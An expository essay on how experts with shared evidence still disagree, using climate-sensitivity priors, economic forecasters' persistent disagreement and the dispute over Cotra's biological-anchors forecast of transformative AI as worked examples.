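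| Uniform in sensitivity, up to 10 °C | 23% |
| Uniform in sensitivity, up to 20 °C | 35% |

The last two rows differ only in where the prior stops. Annan and Hargreaves (2020) make this one of their main criticisms in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*. A prior that is flat up to 20 °C gives a 70% chance of more than 6 °C, although researchers had defended the uniform prior as a statement of ignorance. They cannot simply remove the limit, because if the evidence leaves any chance that the extra heat loss is zero, the tail never approaches zero and the probabilities no longer add up to 1. Annan and Hargreaves found that 10 °C was the most common cut-off and that it was hard to justify. One alternative they tried was a prior with a long but shrinking tail, which gives even odds of exceeding 5 °C and needs no cut-off.

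Annan and Hargreaves also show how researchers can assume a flat prior without noticing. In their example, someone times a stone falling from a man's head height at 0.60 seconds, using a stopwatch with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. If we read the measurement directly as a probability distribution for the true time, there is a 16% chance that the man is under 60 cm tall and another 16% chance that he is over 3.5 metres (the paper prints 4.5, but its formula gives 3.5). If we start instead from what is known about men's heights, the stopwatch adds almost no information. Several published estimates of climate sensitivity were produced by reading measurements as probabilities in the same way. Annan and Hargreaves found that many of these results were still reasonable, but the researchers had used priors that they probably would not have chosen openly.

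Both of them were also among the authors of the 2020 assessment, which reports what happens to the full result under each prior:

| Evidence and prior | Median | 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence, uniform in feedbacks | 3.1 °C | 3.9 °C | 4.7 °C |
| All evidence, uniform in sensitivity | 3.5 °C | 4.5 °C | 5.7 °C |
| No process evidence, uniform in feedbacks | 3.1 °C | 4.1 °C | 5.2 °C |
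| No process evidence, uniform in sensitivity | 3.7 °C | 5.2 °C | 6.9 °C |

With all the evidence included, changing the prior moves the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity by 1 °C but the 5th by only 0.1 °C. Without the process evidence, it moves the 95th by 1.7 °C, so the prior matters more when there is less evidence.

Sherwood and colleagues preferred the first prior for a physical reason. In their model, a uniform prior on sensitivity requires assuming in advance that the feedbacks tend to cancel one another. A scientist who learned something about melting ice would then have to become more confident about clouds, without any new observations of clouds. I don't think the usual appeal to ignorance answers this objection, but the objection only counts against the uniform prior on sensitivity and doesn't prove the first prior right.

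### Challenges from both sides

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reanalysed the three lines of evidence in 2022 and got a narrower and substantially lower range. He used an "objective" Bayesian method, which computes the prior with a formula instead of leaving the choice to the analyst. Lewis (2025) maintains in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* that he found and corrected errors in the 2020 assessment.

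Sherwood (2025) replied that the estimate was lower because Lewis had reinterpreted the evidence in one direction, and narrower mainly because of a prior that few colleagues accept. He asked Lewis to report how far each change in method or evidence had moved the median and the range. Sherwood was right to ask for this swap test, because a reader who sees only the two final ranges cannot tell whether they differ because of a corrected error or a different prior. Annan and Hargreaves object more generally that objective priors of this kind give zero probability to possibilities the observations cannot test.

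James Hansen and his colleagues think the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity is too low. *Climate Sensitivity*, justdean's newsletter summary of recent results, gives their 2023 estimate as 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, derived largely from the warming at the end of the last ice age. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) puts the probability that the sensitivity is substantially above 3 °C at more than 99%. Hansen and Kharecha object to the IPCC's method, blaming its lower figure on a "disproportionate emphasis on global climate modeling". But their case also depends on disputed evidence that aerosol cooling grew between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate.

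According to the same newsletter, Cooper and colleagues (2024) corrected the ice-age record for the pattern effect, which Hansen's team had not done, and obtained a sensitivity of 2.1–4.1 °C. The two sides share most of their evidence here but disagree about the model that connects a cold climate to a warm one. Being 99% sure seems hard to justify while that correction is in dispute.

Hansen's team has also made predictions that others can check. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, attribute about half of a recent 0.4 °C jump in global temperature to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and most of the rest to a 2020 rule that cut aerosols from ships. In July 2026 they forecast, in *Beware Media Hype. It's Not the El Nino!*, that 2026 would be hotter than 2024, although each of its first six months had been cooler. For that to happen,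 the last six months would have to be about 0.11 °C warmer on average than in 2024. They deserve credit for stating this in advance. But they expect a record because of both high sensitivity and a recent rise in forcing, so a record would not show how much each contributed.

### Faster warming and the energy imbalance

A March 2026 study by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the solar cycle from five temperature records. The remaining warming sped up from about 0.2 °C per decade in 1970–2015 to 0.35 °C over the next decade. *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery* (Paddison, 2026) reports that the climate scientist Michael Mann saw no evidence of an acceleration. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) thinks Foster and Rahmstorf's methods are generally sound, but points out that they ignore the uncertainty in removing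 natural variation.

Lenssen also explains that the finding changes projections of future warming little, because the observed warming already falls within the range of climate models screened for a plausible response to rising carbon dioxide, and those models project an acceleration at about this time. Faster warming does not require a higher sensitivity if the forcing is also rising faster. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) attributes the current human-caused warming rate of 0.27 °C per decade to record greenhouse gas emissions and weakening aerosol cooling.

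Satellite measurements of the energy imbalance may provide further evidence. The same indicators put the imbalance at 1.12 watts per square metre, up from 0.79 in the IPCC's 2021 report. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the trend from 2001 to 2023 with climate models. Models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce it, especially when the team looked separately at reflected sunlight and outgoing heat. This new data counts against the low end of the sensitivity range.

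This evidence constrains the high end less, because simple models with a fairly high sensitivity also fail to reproduce the trend. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) uses a model with a sensitivity of about 4 °C, which gives an imbalance of 1.2 watts, close to the observed 1.0 ± 0.2, but a trend of only 0.1 watts per decade against an observed 0.45 ± 0.18. Changing the parameters does not help, so the paper suggests changing the structure, for example by letting the feedbacks vary over time. Vrouwenvelder, in *Climate change could be more severe than previously predicted*, mentions ocean temperature patterns and aerosols as other possible reasons why models miss the trend. If aerosols are the cause, part of the trend comes from the forcing and is not evidence about sensitivity. The satellites that could help to separate these explanations are due for decommissioning.

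Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) conclude from observations of ice in clouds that climate sensitivity is moderate (*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*).

### What narrowed the range

The low end of the estimated range has moved more than the high end. Few assessments now include 1.5 °C as a serious possibility, and Sherwood and colleagues found anything below 2 °C hard to reconcile with any of their three lines of evidence. With their alternative assumptions included, their 66% range was 2.3–4.5 °C. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, compares this with the IPCC's 2007 range of 2.0–4.5 °C.

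New evidence and a new method both helped narrow the range. Earlier reviews had judged the same three lines of evidence broadly consistent but had not combined them formally. When Sherwood and colleagues left out the process evidence, the 66% range was still only 2.4–4.1 °C, little more than half as wide as Charney's. Leaving out all the evidence from past climates gave 2.6–4.6 °C. So no single line was responsible for the narrowing, and much of it came from combining them. But the team could defend combining them only because recent research had improved the understanding of clouds and explained why the historical record might understate the sensitivity. The large climate models' own estimates of sensitivity contributed little, since they had spread further apart.

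Researchers still only partly agree on method. The IPCC no longer counts every model equally, but Lewis rejects the 2020 assessment's priors and Hansen rejects the IPCC's reliance on climate models. Marvel and Webb propose that future assessments settle the evidence and the list of candidate models in advance, and ask experts only for their priors. They illustrate this with three imaginary experts. A and B start with different broad priors but reach almost the same answer after seeing the evidence. C is nearly certain that the Earth loses an extra 3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.3 °C, and barely changes that estimate after seeing the evidence. Marvel and Webb would weight all three equally at first, then adjust the weights by how well each prior predicted the evidence, which leaves C with almost no influence on the combined estimate.

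## Economic forecasters who read the same statistics

Economists at banks, universities and research firms use the figures that governments publish on growth, prices and employment to forecast the next year or two, and they can usually see what their colleagues predict. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* (2020) examines a survey of professional forecasters and finds that their disagreement is surprisingly persistent, even as the outcome they are predicting becomes less uncertain.

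### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their estimates are common knowledge. Having the same prior means that they would agree if they had the same information. Their estimates are common knowledge if both know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The information behind the estimates can be completely different.

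Aumann's example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two people each toss it once in private. The one who gets heads estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails estimates it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Reaching the same estimate is harder if neither person knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Three heads in four tosses also give an estimate of 2/3, so neither can infer the other's evidence from the estimate alone. Each person revises a little, announces the new estimate and revises again, until the estimates are equal.

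The proof starts with all the situations in which it would be common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. Ann's estimate is 0.6 in all of them, whatever her reasons, so someone with her prior who knew only that one of these situations was real would also say 0.6. By the same argument, someone with Ben's prior who knew only this would say 0.4. But Ann and Ben have the same prior, so the two answers must be equal, and therefore no such situation can exist.

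Two forecasters can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. Suppose the economy has four equally likely futures, numbered 1 to 4, and 1 and 4 bring a recession. Ann's evidence shows whether the future is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben's evidence shows only whether it is 4. If the future is in fact 1, Ann puts the chance of a recession at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his, because the future might be 3, and then she couldn't rule out 4, where his estimate would be 1. They can therefore go on disagreeing.

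Talking ends the disagreement. When Ben announces 1/3, he publicly rules out future 4. If Ann had known that the future was 3 or 4, she would now be certain that it was 3 and would say 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, which tells Ben that the future is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each could have received only a finite number of different pieces of information. But for any number of rounds, one can construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round, when they agree.

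Two ideal reasoners who exchange estimates do not always reach the answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so neither has a reason to revise, although together they know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that a single exchange of estimates almost always does lead ideal reasoners to the pooled answer.

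### Can people honestly disagree?

Economists and other experts rarely converge like this. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) call a disagreement honest when the parties respect each other's abilities and accept that each is giving their best estimate of the truth. They argue that most disagreements do not meet this standard.

Their case depends on how many of Aumann's assumptions can be relaxed. If people are only fairly confident of each other's estimates, rather than certain, their disagreement should still be small. They can have biases, as long as they try to correct for them. They don't have to know each other's exact numbers, as long as both know who has the higher estimate. The assumption that matters is the common prior.

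Cowen and Hanson also describe a test in which John and Mary both see a car drive away. John says it is six years old, and Mary, after hearing him, says three. Her answer should already take account of anything she learned from John's estimate. If John makes equally good use of her answer, she should be unable to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In practice she can predict that it will be above three, because people adjust their estimates too little towards each other's.

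Cowen and Hanson argue that people disagree because they trust their own reasoning more than the evidence justifies. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People criticise such self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that those who disagree because of it are dishonest by their own standards.

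A listener can hardly ever prove that two particular people are being irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, would be rational given some background. Cowen and Hanson's test therefore works better on the pattern of many conversations than on a single one.

A more fundamental reply is that people need not share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann pointed out that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. He did not think this settled the matter, because each may believe that the other makes systematic errors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their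 tastes but not in their prior probabilities.

Cowen and Hanson answer that if every prior is acceptable, then almost every belief is too. Hanson (2006) also argues that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If Mary thinks that she could just as easily have been given John's prior, and he hers, she has no good reason to prefer her own.

Even a common prior may not be enough to produce agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual arguments show at most that rational people share a prior, not that they know they share it. *Public Disagreement* finds that when people's priors are unrelated and hidden, some of their private information never becomes public. If an economist forecasts high growth, for example, a colleague can't tell how much of the forecast reflects good news and how much an optimistic temperament.

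I don't think economists need to settle this argument to understand their own disagreements. An economist's beliefs before the latest figures come out depend on years of training and reading, which nobody could list in full. Whether we call these beliefs a prior or half-forgotten evidence, a colleague can't change them just by forwarding the new figures.

Cowen and Hanson's suspicion has some experimental support. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave people enough information to reach agreement, but the participants kept disagreeing. They discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not information they received directly. This suggests that forecasters should show each other their evidence as well as their forecasts.

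### Why more data may not close a gap

Suppose Ann expects the economy to grow by 3% a year in the long run and Ben expects 2%. Each gives their initial view the same weight as one year of data and averages it with the same published growth figures. After *n* years of data, Ann's estimate is (3 + *n* × the average published figure) / (1 + *n*), and Ben's is the same with 2 in place of 3. The gap between their estimates is therefore 1/(1 + *n*) percentage points, which is half a point after one year and a tenth of a point after nine.

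Now suppose that Ann thinks the official statistics understate growth because they miss improvements in the quality of goods. She adds *d* points to every published figure, but Ben takes the figures as they are. The gap becomes:

*gap = (1 + d × n) / (1 + n)*

| Years of shared data | Both accept the figures | Ann adds 0.5 points | Ann adds 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
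| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.49 |

The effect of the different starting points wears off, but the gap approaches *d* rather than zero. If Ann's correction is larger than the original gap, the same data move the two forecasters further apart.

Ann and Ben can't find out who is right by collecting more figures of the same kind, because these measure only the sum of true growth and the statistical bias. After many years, they will make almost the same forecast of the next published figure but still disagree about true growth. To narrow that disagreement, they would need other evidence, such as a study of how statisticians measure quality.

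Uncertainty about the bias is enough to prevent agreement, even if Ann does not hold a fixed view of it. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect the statistics to be right on average, but are as unsure about the bias as they are about growth. Each will then attribute half of any surprise to growth and half to the bias, so half of their original gap will remain however long they wait. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, finds that when people are uncertain and also disagree about the bias, long exposure to the same data can move their views further apart and further from the truth.

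Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a little uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can be enough to keep people disagreeing. In their basic example, the world is in one of two states, and people see a long series of signals, each with one of two values. If everyone knows how often each signal occurs in each state, the long-run frequency reveals the state, and people with different priors end up agreeing.

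The result changes if people aren't quite sure what the signals mean. Suppose one signal turns up 60% of the time in the long run. Ann thinks this frequency is twice as likely in a healthy economy as in a weak one, while Ben thinks it is half as likely. If both started by giving a healthy economy a probability of 1/2, Ann now gives it 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3. They have already seen unlimited data, so more signals won't bring them closer together.

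Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people would eventually agree, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about the signals can make lasting disagreement almost certain. Each person can be nearly sure of learning the truth but still expect the other to get it wrong. In one standard example, disagreement lasts when the probability of extreme signal frequencies falls off slowly, but not when it falls off as fast as in a bell curve. Beliefs may also move close together for a long time before they separate, so a period of agreement does not prove that people read the data in the same way.

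People can reasonably change their minds about what a signal means. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they should start to suspect that their instruments are faulty.

Financial markets provide evidence that people interpret the same news differently. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, studied trading volumes and stock returns around public announcements and found a pattern that did not fit the usual assumption that everyone interprets an announcement identically. They found that stock analysts' revisions to their forecasts of company earnings did not fit that assumption either.

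### What surveys of forecasters show

Surveys that ask economists for forecasts at several horizons help to separate differences in evidence from differences in models. Patton and Timmermann's *Why do forecasters disagree?* (2010) compared long-run and short-run forecasts of the US economy. The forecasts covered growth and inflation up to two years ahead, according to Binder, McElroy and Sheng's *Term Structure of Uncertainty*. Forecasters disagreed most at the longest horizons.

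A small calculation shows why this counts against private information as the main cause. Suppose that growth tends to return to a long-run average, and that half of any deviation disappears each quarter. If one forecaster has better data than another and so puts current growth one point higher, their forecasts differ by 0.5 points for the next quarter but by only 0.004 points for eight quarters ahead. If they instead have the same data but differ by half a point on the long-run average, their forecasts differ by 0.25 points for the next quarter and by almost 0.5 points for eight quarters ahead.

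If forecasters disagree because some have better information about the present, their disagreement should shrink as the forecast horizon grows. If they disagree about how the economy works, it should increase. Patton and Timmermann found that it increased. They also found that differences in views persisted over time, and concluded that these differences came from forecasters' priors or models, not their information. The effect of the horizon alone can't separate priors from models, because a forecaster's belief about average growth could predate the data or come from a theory about productivity.

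Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, tried to go further with the same survey, using data from several countries. In their model, forecasters could disagree because they started from different beliefs, gave those beliefs different weights when news arrived, or interpreted the news differently.

With 24 months to go, the initial beliefs explained nearly all of the disagreement. Lahiri and Sheng found that as the date approached, the share due to these beliefs fell to 30%, while the share due to different interpretations rose from almost nothing to 70%. The weights explained very little of the disagreement. When Ann adds half a point to each figure, her disagreement with Ben develops in the same way, because the difference in their starting points fades but they still interpret the figures differently.

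These percentages are accurate only if the three causes are the right ones to consider. If some forecasters hadn't yet looked at the latest figures, the resulting disagreement would have to be attributed to one of the three. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* allows for this by combining different priors, models and degrees of inattention.

### Forecasters with old figures

Two people can have different evidence even if every statistic is public, because one of them may not have looked at the latest figures. N. Gregory Mankiw, Ricardo Reis and Justin Wolfers used this idea in 2003 to explain why people disagree about inflation. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) summarises their argument that people update their information at different times, so at any moment their forecasts rest on figures of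 different ages. The same review mentions a 2013 study in which Philippe Andrade and Hervé Le Bihan found that professional forecasters also update infrequently.

Suppose each person has a 25% chance of looking at the latest data in any quarter. At any time, about 32% of people will have information at least a year old. If inflation then jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there, a quarter of people will notice at once and raise their forecasts, while the rest will still forecast 2%. Disagreement will rise sharply and then fade as the others catch up. This kind of disagreement is easy to resolve, because people who are behind only have to read the news.

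Old information doesn't always make forecasters disagree. Shrestha and colleagues describe a "stale consensus" among forecasters who share one model of a quantity that tends to return to its long-run average, but who last checked it at different times. As their information gets older, these forecasters become less certain, but their forecasts move closer together.

The expected squared difference between two forecasts is:

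*S² × ρ^(2m) × (1 − ρ^(2g))*

*S²* is the quantity's long-run variance, ρ is the share of a deviation that remains after one period, *m* is the age of the newer information, and *g* is how much older the other forecaster's information is. As *m* grows, the difference shrinks towards zero, while each forecaster's own expected squared error grows towards *S²*. With ρ = 0.85 and random shocks that have a standard deviation of 1, the values they use in a simulation, the formulas give these results:

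| Age of the two forecasters' information (periods) | Typical gap between their forecasts | Typical error of the better-informed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.20 | 1.86 |

In the last row, the two forecasters nearly agree because both have fallen back on the long-run average. An outsider who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would be badly wrong. If the quantity wandered with no tendency to return to an average, the typical gap between their forecasts would stay the same however old both sets of information were.

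This result is mathematical, but consumer surveys also show that uncertainty and disagreement can move in opposite directions. Using a monthly survey of US consumers from 1978 to 2020, Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2023) found in *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* that consumers disagreed less about the economy during recessions, when uncertainty is usually high. They explain this by the source of the uncertainty rather than by old information. In their model, larger shocks to the whole economy increase uncertainty but reduce disagreement, whereas noisier private information increases both.

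Patton and Timmermann found the opposite among professionals, who disagreed most in recessions. They suggest that forecasters then rely more on their prior beliefs. The two studies also measured different things. The consumer index compares the percentage of people who say conditions are better with the percentage who say they are worse. If 90% say "worse" and none say "better", the index is close to its minimum, even if those people have very different ideas of how bad things are. Economists' numerical forecasts, by contrast, will differ if they all predict a recession but disagree about its depth.

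### Why the cause affects how to combine forecasts

People who must act on conflicting forecasts usually want to combine them into one, and the best way to do that depends on why the forecasts differ. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* compares three explanations for why they differ.

The traditional account treats forecasts like repeated readings from an imperfect instrument. In this account, each forecaster tries to estimate the same "true" probability and makes a random error. Averaging the forecasts then makes sense because the errors tend to cancel out.

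In Lu Hong and Scott Page's "interpreted signal" account, forecasters interpret the same event using different mental models. For instance, two people may watch the same campaign speech, one attending to what the candidate says and the other to how the audience reacts. The best combined forecast can then lie outside the range of the individual forecasts. But the account does not specify how each interpretation relates to the outcome, so it gives no formula for finding that combined forecast.

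The "partial information" account assumes that forecasters share one correct probability model but each use a different part of the available information. The paper illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a toss that lands heads. Both correctly put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the best combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 4/5, because a fair coin is less likely to land heads twice than once.

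The average is 2/3 in both cases, so averaging loses information when the forecasters saw different tosses. This explains why combined forecasts often become more accurate when researchers "extremize" them, moving the average further towards 0 or 1. The less the forecasters' information overlaps, the more extremizing is appropriate. Here the overlap can't be worked out from the forecasts alone, since both people say 2/3 either way.

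If two economists who have read the same report each put the chance of a recession at 70%, the combined probability should stay at 70%. It should probably be higher if one has studied bank lending and the other factory orders.

In *Partial Information Framework* (2015), Satopää, Jensen and colleagues tested the partial-information account on two sets of real predictions. One came from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on international events. In the other, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. In both cases, methods based on the account were more accurate than the usual averages and medians, which suggests that the forecasters' differences were not just random error.

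The students all saw the same photographs, so they had the same evidence in the ordinary sense. Their "information" differed only in which details they used. One might judge by the face and another by the shoulders, which is close to what Hong and Page call interpretation. The framework also assumes that forecasters are calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If two economists both say 70% because they use the same faulty model, extremizing makes the combined forecast worse.

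Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analysed tournament forecasters with the bias, information and noise model, which drops the assumption that forecasts are calibrated. The model splits the differences between forecasts and outcomes into systematic error (bias), variation that is correlated with the outcome (information), and variation that isn't (noise).

For example, suppose a recession begins in 20% of years. A forecaster assigns recession an average probability of 50% in those years and 25% in the others, or 30% overall. The forecaster therefore has a pessimistic bias of 10 points. The 25-point difference between the two kinds of year reflects the forecaster's information.

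Each part needs a different correction. An analyst can subtract a known bias, and averaging several forecasters reduces noise. When forecasters have different information, the analyst should combine it, which may mean extremizing the average. This breakdown is less specific than the three levels, because a bias of 10 points could come from a poor model, an unusual prior or too much trust in one source. It also requires many outcomes, and ten years of data may contain only one or two recessions.

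## The dispute over forecasting AI from the computing power of brains

Economists who disagree about growth can test their models on decades of past growth. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so its forecasters also disagree about what could help predict when it will arrive. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Few forecasters defend that date now, but the argument over it is a good example of a dispute about method, because both sides had seen much the same evidence and disagreed about whether such a calculation was useful at all.

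### From the brain to 2050

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the model step by step. The model treats computing power as the main obstacle and measures it in arithmetic operations. Cotra first asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could pay for them.

For the first step, Cotra used several hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. For this anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that their average brain was like a roundworm's.

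The remaining anchors suppose that the system must process experience with about as much computing power as a brain. They differ in how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, it has. The neural network anchors take the number typical of today's networks at that scale, and the genome anchor takes the number of bytes in human DNA. The cost of training is then roughly:

*operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons*

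A system with more parameters needs more training samples. Cotra's model also depends on the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better. A system that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might have to wait months. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the model, and split the neural network anchor into three ranges of horizon length.

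| Hypothesis | Operations needed (central estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | | 10% |

The percentages are weights that Cotra assigned to the models by judgement. Their running total down the table passes 50% in the medium-horizon row, at around 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

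For the second step, Cotra extrapolated three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

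Until they reach their limits, these trends together multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.5 each year, or by ten every two and a half years. Someone who assumed short lessons rather than medium ones would therefore expect transformative AI about six years earlier. Switching from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor would push the forecast back by more than thirty years.

With Cotra's weights, the model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median of 2052 to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, when something other than computing power might delay transformative AI, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found another way to build it.

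### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superhuman AI since the 1990s, thought that forecasting AI from the computing power of brains was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with several generations of forecasters, he argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge about building minds accumulates, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. He argues that only the first can be plotted on a graph, and that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

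Yudkowsky's best argument is an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

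Yudkowsky also points to earlier attempts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but this didn't produce human-level AI. Later forecasters replaced the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to evolve one, and Cotra replaced that with the computation needed to train one. Each thought that the last person had merely picked the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky also cites a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast, made in 2020, was 2050.

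Cotra's wide range of dates doesn't answer this objection. If the brain is irrelevant, 2050 is a meaningless centre for the range, however wide the range is. In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky claims that the calculation would have produced much the same answer whether AI was near or far, so it should hardly change anyone's prior. This is a claim about method, since it amounts to giving Cotra's model almost no weight.

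Yudkowsky also objected to the model's structure. If better algorithms steadily halve the computing power a task needs, then the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks of more than a few layers. In his own model, progress comes from new methods that use computation differently.

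That model creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because if researchers can be expected to find methods that need less computing power than Cotra's, then hers gives a rough latest date, which is useful information. He has his imagined opponents make this point and admits that there is "some justice to that". He then distinguishes his claim that biological estimates tell us very little about the date from his own reasons for expecting an earlier one. He offered few numbers, though *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that he had made, not entirely seriously, with the economist Bryan Caplan.

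### Karnofsky's reply

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had called Cotra's approach the best available way to make a best guess. He answered Yudkowsky by defending it as a bound. Cotra had argued that by the time developers could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody would probably have built transformative AI in that way or a cheaper one. She had not assumed that developers would actually use brute force.

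Forecasting AI from the computing power of brains works only if the brute-force route would succeed at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and guessed that networks like GPT-3 would improve little beyond roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar probably would work, given decades of further tinkering. They disagreed about how AI works, so this part of the dispute was about models, and later events could test it.

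Karnofsky found the history less persuasive because he thought past forecasts fitted Platt's law only loosely. His own median was 40 years away, while people he knew had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. He also regarded Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010–2020 as a success, because if transformative AI arrives around 2060, that estimate will have been much better than the common view that it was nowhere near.

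He accepted that Cotra's report gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He objected mostly that they lacked strong arguments and that such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. That burden of proof is a prior, and no calculation about brains could settle how strong it should be.

### The rate that Cotra underestimated

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checked the forecast against figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch's data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Her main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200%.

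Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had therefore grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations by 2020 methods, a trillion times more than GPT-3, developers would get there in 22 years, or 2042, at the expected rate. (Cotra's own date was later, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.) At the actual rate, they would need 12 years. Correcting only the forecast of algorithmic progress gives 13 years.

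Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but not at a transformative system nobody has built. Later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 classifier was an easy task. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in her estimate, and the choice of task accounts for the other 70%.

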